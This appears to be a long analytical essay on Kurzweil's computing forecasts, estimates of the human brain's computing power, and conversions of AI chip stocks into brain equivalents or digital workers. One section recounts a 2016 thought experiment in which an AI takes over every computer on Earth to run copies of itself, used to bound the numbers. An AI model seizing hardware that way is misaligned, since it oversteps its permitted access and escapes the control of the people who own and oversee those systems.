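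The defence works only if enough computing eventually produces intelligence. Kurzweil never claimed that hardware alone was enough. He expected software to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain, and argued that brain scans were improving exponentially. AI Impacts points out that he never compared the speed of reverse-engineering with the speed of hardware progress, so his argument did not guarantee that the software would be ready in time.

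Companies built today's leading AI systems by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text, not by copying the brain's design. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicted a similar approach, with computers learning by reading the world's literature, but he considered reverse-engineering the brain the more compelling route.

### The dispute with Modis

The physicist Theodore Modis objected to the extrapolation itself, arguing in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that natural growth follows S-curves, which look exponential at first. An S-curve that has reached 13% of its ceiling differs from the matching exponential by only 15%. Modis looked at American oil production, transistor counts and world population, and concluded that once a trend starts to seriously affect society, it can grow by at most another factor of about 14.

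In a reply that the publisher printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil said his book had made the same point about S-curves. He argued that individual paradigms level off, but that computing per dollar had kept growing through several of them. Modis had anticipated this argument, writing that a series of S-curves forms a larger S-curve that also levels off. Kurzweil accepted that physics sets an ultimate limit but thought computing could still improve by a factor of trillions.

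They therefore agreed that growth would end but disagreed about when. It is hard to estimate a curve's ceiling from its early part, as Modis's own examples show. An S-curve fitted to world population from 1900 to 2009 is already flattening, while one fitted to data since the time of Christ has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people.

The ceilings Modis predicted have proved too low since 2012. He expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise at most eightfold before levelling off. His latest example, an Intel processor, had 3.1 billion transistors, while Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion, though it is a different type of chip. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to reach only 33% of people before a long lull, but more than two-thirds of the world's population is now online. Computing per dollar has doubled every 16 months on average since 2005, which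 implies a rise of about 300-fold between 2012 and 2023. Kurzweil said in his reply that this trend was speeding up, but he was largely wrong too.

Modis had also argued that American economic output was following an S-curve. Kurzweil answered that output is not an information technology and has nothing to do with his thesis. This is hard to reconcile with the 2005 appendix, where he wrote that exponential growth in technology produces exponential growth in the economy. Kurzweil may be right that computing can keep improving while the economy slows, but then his law is no reason to expect explosive economic growth.

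The two also disagreed about a chart of milestones from the Big Bang to the internet. Modis had collected the data, and Kurzweil used them in his book to show that major changes were arriving faster and faster. Modis warned that the data were weak. One source listed events without dates, so he added the dates himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and a third was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online. People also remember recent events better than distant ones, which could make change appear to accelerate even if it did not. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complains more generally that Kurzweil sees exponential curves everywhere.

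Modis fitted two curves to the milestones. The first was hyperbolic, with the gaps between milestones roughly halving each time, so that infinitely many would have arrived by about 2023. The second was an S-curve, which put the next milestone in 2033. Modis's later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, reports that the milestones the hyperbolic curve predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 never came. This does not refute Kurzweil, because that curve is much steeper than his doubling every decade. The update also suggests that the 2033 milestone could be a group of advances including AI. Someone else might say that AI had already produced a milestone, and with so much left to judgement, the milestones cannot settle the dispute.

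### The forecast for 2029

In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test and be able to do anything a human can do, as he recalled on Science Friday in 2024. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil told Bessemer that AI experts at a Stanford conference had expected this to take a hundred years. By 2024 he considered his own date pessimistic.

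At the end of 2026, the forecast looks good. AI systems can do software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the evaluation group METR finds that this length is increasing rapidly. They have also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A machine will very probably pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029, if none has already.

Human-level ability in everything is less certain. JD Supra's *Ray Kurzweil’s New Book* reports that Kurzweil sets the standard at the highest human level in every field. EDRM's *Ray Kurzweil’s New Book* (2024) reports that he thought language models still forgot earlier parts of a conversation, lacked common sense and missed social cues such as tone of voice. Models have since improved on all three, but they still make mistakes that a competent person would not, and robots remain far behind people at most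 physical work. Even if Kurzweil misses this stricter target, he could still be much closer than the experts who expected it to take a century.

This success gives little support to the hardware curve, because $1,000 of computing did not reach the level Kurzweil had forecast. AI companies spent far more, running their models on thousands of chips at once. A brain's worth of computing also did not bring human-level AI by itself. Japan's K computer passed 10^16 calculations per second in 2011, only a year later than Kurzweil had projected for supercomputers, but capable language models took another decade.

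Better algorithms were also essential. Kurzweil had stressed their importance in his reply to Modis, citing a planning problem that computers could solve about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. His formula measures only calculations per dollar, so it leaves out the gains from algorithms, which were the larger factor in this example.

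## How much computing does a human brain do?

Kurzweil's two figures for the human brain, 10^16 and 10^14 calculations per second, differ by a factor of 100. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists a much wider range of estimates, from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. The estimates vary so much because researchers disagree about how the brain works and how much of its activity a computer would have to copy.

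*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough review of the question. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the brain's computing power. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform any cognitive task as well as a human brain, given the right software. He thought there was less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

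### Counting spikes through synapses

A neuron is a cell that sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, to other neurons. Each spike travels along a fibre and reaches other neurons at junctions called synapses, where it makes each receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to send its own spike. The size of this effect is the synapse's weight, which changes as the brain learns.

The most common method assumes that the brain's useful work consists of these signals, and multiplies three numbers. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), gives the following values.

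1. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses.
2. The average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times per second. Multiplying this by the number of synapses gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second.
3. A computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each one. The total is then 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

One operation is enough if the computer only has to add the synapse's weight to a running total for the receiving neuron. Allowing up to 100 covers possible complications. This third number is an assumption about what matters, not a measurement, and it adds as much to the width of the range as the other two combined. With 10^14 spikes through synapses per second, the total is 10^14 FLOP/s at one operation per spike, 10^16 at 100, and 10^17 at 1,000.

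Earlier writers used the same method with much higher firing rates. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) assumed 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. He rounded the result to 10^17 operations per second and thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower. In 1999, Kurzweil assumed 200 calculations per second at each of 10^14 connections. His 2005 upper figure of 10^19 allows 1,000 calculations per signal because signals can interact in complicated ways inside the receiving neuron.

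| Estimate | Synapses | Signals per second at each | Operations per signal | Total per second | Total at one signal per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 | 2.5 × 10^17 | 2.5 × 10^15 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10^16 | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, 2005, upper estimate | 10^14 | 200 | 1,000 | 2 × 10^19 | 10^17 |
| Carlsmith, low | 10^14 | 0.1 | 1 | 10^13 | 10^14 |
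| Carlsmith, high | 10^15 | 1 | 100 | 10^17 | 10^17 |

Some neurons can fire hundreds of times per second, but most are quiet at any given moment, so the average is far lower. If neurons average one signal per second, all the estimates in the table fall within Carlsmith's range. This agreement only weakly supports the range, because the estimates share a method. As Carlsmith points out, if that method is wrong, none of them is a good guide.

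Recent work mostly repeats this approach. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) counts each spike of a neuron with N synapses as N − 1 FLOPs, because summing N inputs takes N − 1 additions. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 and treats anything from 10^15 to 10^17 as reasonable. None of these papers has new evidence that would narrow the range.

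### How much detail does a neuron need?

A computer that imitates a brain must also calculate when each neuron fires, and the number of operations this takes depends on the model of the neuron. *Developing a supervised training algorithm for limited precision feed-forward spiking neural networks* (2011) reproduces a well-known comparison of how many operations different models need to simulate one neuron for one millisecond. Multiplying a model's count by 1,000 milliseconds and 86 billion neurons gives an estimate of the operations per second for the whole brain.

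| Model | What the computer tracks | FLOP per millisecond | FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | A running total of inputs that triggers a spike at a threshold | 5 | 4.3 × 10^14 |
| Izhikevich | Two linked quantities that reproduce many firing patterns | 13 | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | The channels that let charged particles through the cell's membrane | 1,200 | 1.0 × 10^17 |

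The top of Carlsmith's range roughly covers the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which he expects many computational neuroscientists to consider more detailed than necessary.

When a simulation does its calculations matters even more. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, explain that many simulations update every neuron and synapse about every 0.1 milliseconds, whether or not a spike has arrived. Even at one operation per update, the synapses alone would require 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s. An event-driven simulation, which calculates a synapse's effect only when a spike reaches it, can reduce the total by several orders of magnitude.

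Some researchers think all these models leave out most of what a neuron does. Dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, can produce their own local spikes, so one neuron may carry out several steps of calculation before it fires. Proteins and chemical signals also change how neurons respond. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues used an artificial neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a single neuron. Carlsmith calculates that running such a network for every neuron could take about 10^21 FLOP/s. His survey includes another estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s that also counts computation in dendrites. At the extreme, the neuroscientist Henry Markram has estimated that simulating the brain's molecules in real time would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s.

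These estimates depend on how much of a neuron's complexity a computer has to copy. The same method of counting parts would badly overestimate the speed of an ordinary chip. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and a clock that ticks nearly two billion times a second. Counting one operation per transistor per tick gives more than 10^20 operations per second, over 100,000 times the 10^15 FLOP/s that the chip can perform. Most of the transistors' activity carries out small parts of each arithmetic operation or moves data around. If a brain also needs many small physical events for each useful step, a program that performed those steps directly could need far less computation than any simulation of neurons. Carlsmith considers this one of several reasons why even 10^13 FLOP/s might be too high. Another is that groups of neurons often behave alike, so modelling each one separately may be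 unnecessary.

Slow processes in the brain also add little to the total. If some chemical process altered every neuron once a minute, and each alteration took a million operations to calculate, this would add less than 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower figures stronger than those for higher ones, but Zanichelli and colleagues think the question of how much detail is necessary is still open and that only experiments can settle it.

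Many of the highest published figures are for brain emulation, which must reproduce a brain's internal workings as well as perform its tasks. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave figures from 10^15 FLOP/s, for a model of whole populations of neurons, to 10^43 FLOP/s, for a model of the random behaviour of single molecules. People at a workshop on the subject mostly expected the requirement to lie between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. Those figures are relevant to copying a particular person's brain, but a machine that does a researcher's job need not work like a brain.

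### Scaling up from the retina

Another method starts with a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, then scales up to the whole brain. Moravec used the retina, a thin layer of nerve tissue in the eye that performs the first stage of vision. He assumed that its job is to detect edges and motion, and estimated from robot vision programs that this takes about 10^9 calculations per second. He treated the whole brain as equal to about 100,000 retinas, which gave 10^14 calculations per second.

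Both numbers are uncertain. The brain is between 1,000 and a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares weight, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Carlsmith therefore gets 10^12 to 10^15 from Moravec's starting figure. The retina also does more than Moravec assumed. It can anticipate the path of a moving object, adapt to changes in light, and signal when something expected fails to appear.

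Neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately might need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, which implies 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. But the amount of computing these networks need depends partly on their design, and a more efficient program might do the same job with less. Estimates from this method therefore range from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

The retina may also be a poor sample of the brain, because it is more specialized and changes less with experience. Bostrom thought this was unlikely to make Moravec's figure too low. He reasoned that evolution has probably optimized a simple task like finding edges more thoroughly than higher thought, so the rest of the brain should be at least as inefficient as the retina.

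Estimates based on other parts of the brain differ. Kurzweil's 2005 book used a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region involved in movement. The simulation needed about 10^8 calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron, which scales up to 10^15 for the whole brain. His whole-brain estimate from programs that locate the source of a sound was 10^14.

Another way to estimate the brain's computing is to compare the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes, with a neural network that recognizes images. An efficient network needs about 10^9 FLOP to classify a picture, and people can recognize about ten pictures a second, so matching their pace takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. The visual cortex has perhaps 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so scaling this figure up to the whole brain gives 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s. But the network clearly does less than the visual cortex,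 which also helps with prediction, learning and the control of movement, and in 2020 such networks still made mistakes that people would not. The correct adjustment is unknown, but the starting figure is so low that Carlsmith takes it as weak evidence that his range is not much too low.

### Limits from energy and communication

Physics sets an upper limit on some kinds of computation. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. In 2016, Sandberg used a lower energy per bit and calculated a limit of 1.6 × 10^22 bits per second.

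If a computer needs at most one FLOP for each bit that the brain erases, then about 10^22 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain. This condition is plausible but not certain, because a physical process can produce a useful result without erasing information, and a computer might still need many operations to calculate that result. Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight, though several of the experts he consulted were confident of the limit.

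The brain probably processes far less information than its energy supply would physically allow. Carlsmith cites a 1998 study by Laughlin and colleagues, which estimated that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the minimum energy needed to handle information. If this applied to the whole brain, it would process roughly 10^14 to 10^17 bits per second. This is close to the range from counting spikes, although that range is in FLOPs rather than bits.

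Communication gives another comparison, because computers spend much of their time and energy moving data rather than calculating. A standard test for supercomputers has them search a large random network and counts how many links they follow per second. The unit is traversed edges per second, or TEPS. In AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, each spike through a synapse counts as one traversed edge:

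(1.8 to 3.2) × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = (0.18 to 6.4) × 10^14 TEPS

The best supercomputer in 2014 reached about 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, just inside this range. The comparison assumes that a spike carries about as much information as one step of the search, and that it doesn't matter much how the network is connected. The networks in the test have about 32 links at each point, while a neuron has several thousand.

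AI Impacts then converted the result into FLOP/s using the ratio for supercomputers of the time, about 1.9 billion TEPS for every 10^12 FLOP/s. A brain with the same ratio would perform about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This estimate starts from the same count of spikes through synapses that Carlsmith uses, although AI Impacts describes TEPS as a relatively independent check on other estimates. The conversion amounts to assuming about 530 FLOP for each spike through a synapse. That number reflects how engineers balanced communication against computation in supercomputers in the early 2010s, and there is no particular reason to expect a brain to have the same balance. The TEPS figure is more useful without the conversion, as a reminder that a machine must move signals as well as process them.

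### Enough is not the same as equivalent

Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge nearby is made of steel. Studying the steel bridge might show that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but not the smallest number that could work. The question of how many bricks are "equivalent" to the steel bridge has no clear meaning.

The phrase "equivalent to a human brain" is also ambiguous. It could mean the least computing power that can perform the brain's tasks by any method, the power needed to perform them in a brain-like way, or the power needed by the kind of AI system that people are able to find and build. These could differ enormously. Carlsmith avoids the problem by estimating only how much computing power would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, so his figures don't give a conversion rate between chips and people. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* likewise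 calls its brain equivalent a unit of reference rather than a claim that a given number of FLOP/s would reproduce a mind.

For some tasks, the brain clearly uses more computation than necessary. A phone can play chess better than the world champion while performing far fewer than 10^15 operations per second. But the machine learning researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that at least some tasks probably use most of the brain's resources in a nearly optimal way. If scientific research is such a task, the minimum computation it requires could be close to 10^15 FLOP/s, but if it resembles chess, the minimum could be thousands of times lower.

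In estimating how much computing is enough, Carlsmith also assumes that the machine has all the memory and communication it needs and that its software wastes nothing. No real computer meets those conditions.

### What a speed figure leaves out

Bostrom argued in 1998 that processing speed would limit brain simulations more than memory, because computers had long had about one byte of memory for each operation per second. The ratio has since fallen far below that. El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer, has about 0.003 bytes for each operation per second, and an H100 chip, with 80 gigabytes of memory, has less than 0.0001. Moving data has also lagged behind processing. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, the processing speed of leading hardware has tripled, while the speed of reading from memory has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of links between chips by a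 factor of 1.4.

One H100 can perform the 10^15 FLOP/s of Carlsmith's best guess. But if each synapse stores one byte, as Bostrom suggested, the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would fill the memory of 1,250 to 12,500 H100s. A machine might need much less memory, since many synapses may store the same information or nothing useful.

Reading the memory is a separate problem. An H100 can read about 3.4 × 10^12 bytes per second, so it would take about 300 of them to supply a new one-byte weight for each of 10^15 operations per second. Chips reach their advertised speeds only when they use each number many times after reading it. AI companies do this partly by running the same model for many users at once.

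The largest brain simulations run into these limits. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips, which took 65 seconds to simulate one second of activity. At the model's average firing rate of 7 spikes per second, about 3.3 × 10^14 spikes pass through synapses in each simulated second. By the simplest count, a single H100 would be fast enough to process these in real time. Memory largely determined how many neurons each chip could hold, and the chips ran well below their peak speed because the spikes were sparse and the data needed to process them was scattered.

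An estimate of the computing needed to run a brain also leaves out the computing needed to train it. Training an AI system takes far more computing than using it. One image-recognition network in Carlsmith's report uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture, but training it took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times as much. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain would perform about 6 × 10^23 operations in its first 20 years. Brains also learn from relatively little experience. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, trained on about 4.9 million games, while someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play fewer than 200,000.

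A computer as powerful as a brain would still need the right software, and copying a brain is a difficult way to get it. In 2017 Jonas and Kording tested standard neuroscience methods on a simulation of a simple microprocessor, in which they could observe and change anything. The methods found patterns in the data but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processed information.

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. A single modern chip is powerful enough to simulate them. Yet as of 2020 no simulated worm behaved like a real one in a wide range of situations, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer models reproduce only specific behaviours. The map doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how each cell responds, and a faster computer can't supply that information.

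## How is computing power converted into human brain equivalents?

Suppose that someone had software able to do a human brain's work on ordinary chips. The number of brains the world could run would then depend on how many chips there were and how much of their time went to that software. The calculation fits on one line:

N = (S × s × u) / B

N is the number of human brain equivalents. S is the computing stock, the combined peak speed of all chips in FLOP/s, and s is the share of that stock that runs finished AI systems rather than training new ones or doing unrelated work. Utilization, u, is the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in practice, and B is the FLOP/s that one brain needs.

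A thousand H100 chips have a combined peak speed of 10^18 FLOP/s. If half of them run AI systems at 20% of peak speed, they perform 10^17 useful operations per second. That is equivalent to 100 brains if one brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, 10,000 brains if it performs 10^13, or one brain if it performs 10^17.

For large AI companies, the first three quantities are fairly easy to estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI had access to the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI split them roughly evenly between research and serving users. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), also from Epoch AI, assumed utilization of 5 to 30%. B is much more uncertain than these quantities, since Carlsmith's range for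 the brain alone covers a factor of 10,000.

### A count from 2016

*What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?* (Katja Grace, 2016) considers an AI that takes over every computer on Earth and uses them all to run copies of itself. This sets both s and u to 1.

The estimate of the computing stock comes from AI Impacts (2016), which derived it from hardware spending. People spent between $300 billion and $1.5 trillion on computer hardware in 2015, and the cheapest hardware cost about $3 per billion floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). If computers last three years, the stock was between 3 × 10^20 and 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. A detailed inventory had found 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s for 2007, so AI Impacts used that as the lower end. An earlier estimate of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP/s is too high at these prices, because it would have required the world to spend more than a tenth of its output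 on hardware every year. AI Impacts has since marked its figures as out of date.

Published estimates of the brain's computing power ranged from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, with a median of 10^18. At the median, all the world's computers equalled 200 to 1,500 extra minds. Combining the lowest brain estimate with the highest estimate of the world's computing power gave 50 million minds, and Grace put the maximum at under 100 million, or about 1% of the world's population. At the highest brain estimate, the same computers equalled less than a thousandth of one mind.

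Grace pointed out that a company like Facebook could hire the median result's number of people for a few hundred million dollars a year in wages. Taking over the world's hardware would have been impressive but would not have outweighed everything else going on. Even if the number of minds grew 25% a year, 1,500 would become only about 105 million after fifty years.

The median is a poor choice for B, however, because the list includes very detailed simulations of the brain. With Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15, the computers of 2015 would have equalled 200,000 to 1.5 million minds.

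### The same count in late 2026

An H100 equivalent is a unit for adding up different kinds of chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, so a Google chip that is 2.3 times as fast counts as 2.3 H100s. The speeds come from specifications, so real performance can differ.

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Installation takes time, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. According to Voronoi's *Ranked*, Nvidia sold 2.96 million H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. That was 65.5% of sales by the companies covered, which implies a total of about 4.5 million for the quarter. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.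 If sales kept growing at that pace, buyers added about 29 million more by early December 2026, bringing total sales to roughly 50 million.

Two other figures suggest that this is about right. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that more than 60 large sites hold 12 million H100 equivalents, about 27% of the world's AI computing. That implies 44 million in July, compared with 36 million from the extrapolation, and the difference may come from sites still under construction. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, made in 2025, projected growth of 2.25-fold a year from 10 million, which would give about 50 million at the end of 2026. The New York Times gave a total of about 20 million in July 2026, quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026), but that counts physical chips. One of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips counts as about 2.5 H100s in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*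 (2026).

The table takes each H100 equivalent as 10^15 FLOP/s, its speed on 16-bit numbers.

| Computing stock | FLOP/s | Brains at 10^13 | Brains at 10^15 | Brains at 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computers, end of 2015 (upper estimate) | 1.5 × 10^21 | 150 million | 1.5 million | 15,000 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.7 × 10^21 | 170 million | 1.7 million | 17,000 |
| World AI chips running, end of 2025 (upper estimate) | 1.6 × 10^22 | 1.6 billion | 16 million | 160,000 |
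| World AI chips sold by December 2026 | 5 × 10^22 | 5 billion | 50 million | 500,000 |
| Half of the December 2026 stock at 20% utilization | 5 × 10^21 | 500 million | 5 million | 50,000 |

At the end of 2025, one company had about as much computing power as the upper estimate for the whole world in 2015. Part of the apparent growth comes from a change of unit, because the 2015 figures probably count operations on higher-precision numbers, which chips process more slowly.

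At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, all the AI chips in the world running at full speed would equal 50 million brains, or 0.6% of the human population. The last row is closer to how companies use chips today. They could move chips from training to running AI systems, but raising utilization is harder, and many chips are already used for other work. Epoch estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest was used for tasks such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see on social media.

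Counting 8-bit operations instead would double the figures for AI chips, but limits on memory speed could reduce them by much more. If chips didn't reuse any of the data they read from memory, one brain would need the memory speed of about 300 H100s, and an estimate of 50 million brains would fall to about 170,000. For this reason, AI 2027 counts research agents by how fast chips can read their memory rather than by FLOP/s.

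### Counting tokens instead of brains

Epoch's 2025 estimate for OpenAI counts digital workers instead of using B. One digital worker is the amount of AI output that equals one person's work in a day on tasks AI can already do. The calculation measures output in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.

1. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100 equivalents at the time and used about 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models. They could perform about 10^25 FLOP a day.
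2. GPT-5, the company's main model then, needed somewhere between 100 and 600 billion FLOP to produce a token. That allows between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.
3. Usage gave a similar answer. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, with an assumed average of 4,000 tokens each. Adding a quarter for other software that used the model makes 20 trillion tokens. Epoch combined the two methods and settled on a median of 19 trillion.
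4. People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.
5. A GPT-5 token may not be worth as much as a token of human thought. In METR's tests, the model used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take people an hour. Eight such hours need 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

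Epoch combined these results into a median estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to about 300 million. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million employees.

The same computing can also be divided by the needs of a brain:

10^25 FLOP per day / (10^15 FLOP/s × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 116,000 brains

Epoch rounds the 116,000 brains to 100,000 and describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million workers, but the actual ratio is only about 60. The comparison is also uneven, because the brains work around the clock while the workers do eight-hour days. Replacing each brain would take three people working eight-hour shifts, or 347,000 workers in total. This reduces the gap to about 20-fold and puts the brain-based count just below the bottom of Epoch's interval.

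A gap remains because the AI does each task with less computation than a brain would. A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 2.9 × 10^19 operations in eight hours. Even at the top of Epoch's ranges, with 8 million tokens at 600 billion FLOP each, GPT-5 used about a sixth of that for a day's work. Software tasks, like chess, may take a computer less computation than a brain, or 10^15 may be too high. The tests may also include too little of what makes a working day difficult.

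### Newer counts of workers

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) applies Epoch's method to AI research. It starts with 10^13 tokens a day for OpenAI. In a test of AI research skills, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The paper allows for a tenfold error either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. By comparison, leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers.

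This count assumes that future systems with an expert's ability will need no more computing power than today's systems. That may be optimistic, since a more capable system might need a larger model or many more tokens per problem. The 500,000 tokens also exclude what the models read, which averaged about 29 million tokens per run, or 58 for every token they wrote, according to a passage from the same test quoted in Milkweed's *Compute as People*. A computer can save its earlier calculations so that rereading takes little computing power, but how much this helps depends on the software.

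Milkweed's own method uses prices. AI work that replaced about 13 hours of human labour cost $80, or roughly $6 an hour. This was about half the price of renting an H100 for an hour, so an hour of expert work cost as much as half an hour on one chip. Nvidia's customers had about 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2024, enough for 8 million hours of work every hour. Milkweed compares this with a billion knowledge workers and concludes that AI could replace about 1% of them. But chips can run day and night, so they could cover three eight-hour shifts, equal to the work of 24 million people, or 2.4%.

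At the same rate, 50 million H100 equivalents would replace the working days of 300 million people. That is probably an overestimate, because it assumes that every chip is in use and that the models can do any task with as little computing power as the software tasks they could already do.

01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) gives the lowest of the newer counts, 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026. Each works a 40-hour week and writes 100 tokens a second, with computers kept half idle to handle busy periods. Together, these workers would write about 20 trillion tokens in an eight-hour day. Epoch had estimated almost as many for OpenAI alone a few months earlier, so the worldwide figure looks low unless its tokens come from much more demanding models.

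| Count | Computing covered | One person's working day | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from thinking speed | OpenAI, 2025 | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| Epoch AI, from software tasks | OpenAI, 2025 | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Chan and colleagues | OpenAI | 50,000 to 5 million tokens | 2 to 200 million |
| 01.me | World, early 2026 | 2.9 million tokens | 6.8 million |
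| Milkweed, converted to eight-hour days | World, end of 2024 | 4 hours on an H100 | 24 million |

Estimates of how many tokens equal a day's work range from 50,000 to 8 million, a factor of 160. Better data on chips would therefore do little to narrow the estimates of human brain equivalents.

### Software changes the exchange rate

Each chip produces more as software improves, but a count that holds B fixed grows only when people install more chips. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing speed grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw speed therefore produced about 1.8 times as much agent work as before. Some of this gain came from hardware improvements that FLOP/s doesn't measure, such as faster memory.

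Prices have fallen even faster. Milkweed notes that the price of a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-4 fell from about $40 to $0.10 in less than two years. Chan and colleagues cite price falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year for a given level of performance, depending on the task. Milkweed reasoned that if the cost kept falling tenfold a year, the world would have enough computing power for 10% of knowledge work in 2026 and all of it in 2027.

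This reasoning holds only for a fixed level of ability. If the price of GPT-4's work falls 400-fold, the same money buys 400 times as many workers of GPT-4's quality, but GPT-4 can't do much of the work people now want. Customers move to better models, which may use more computing for each task. The number of workers as good as the best available model can therefore grow much more slowly than the fall in price implies.

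Better software lowers B in the formula, and halving B has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Growth models can therefore treat better software as an increase in the number of researchers.

### Forecasts of the number of digital minds

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* counts individuals rather than workers. It defines a digital mind by outward traits, such as stable goals, a consistent personality, an ability to learn and general intelligence. It leaves open whether such a system would be conscious.

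One of its two methods estimates how many people will adopt each possible use, including virtual friends, assistants, game characters and employees. The median forecast is 4.8 million digital minds in 2030 and about 250 million in 2035. The upper end of the 95% range is 2.3 billion in 2030 and 20 billion in 2035.

The other method, much like Grace's, projects the world's computing stock and divides it by the computing power needed per mind. With moderate growth in computing, and 0.01% of it going to digital minds, the result is 44 million digital minds in 2030 and 530 million in 2035. A more optimistic version, with a share of 0.1%, gives 510 million in 2030 and 14 billion in 2035.

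Such a small share of the chips can support so many minds because each assumed mind needs very little computing power. The benchmark is Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, it could match the speed of human thought with about 1.2 × 10^11 FLOP/s, less than 1/8,000 of Carlsmith's figure for the brain.

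These minds are also hard to add up. The forecast counts roles rather than machines, so if a single model on one group of chips acts as a virtual friend to a hundred people, it counts as a hundred minds. The forecast assumes each virtual friend is active for only six hours a week. Even if we knew there were a billion such minds, we could infer very little about how many researchers the same chips could replace.

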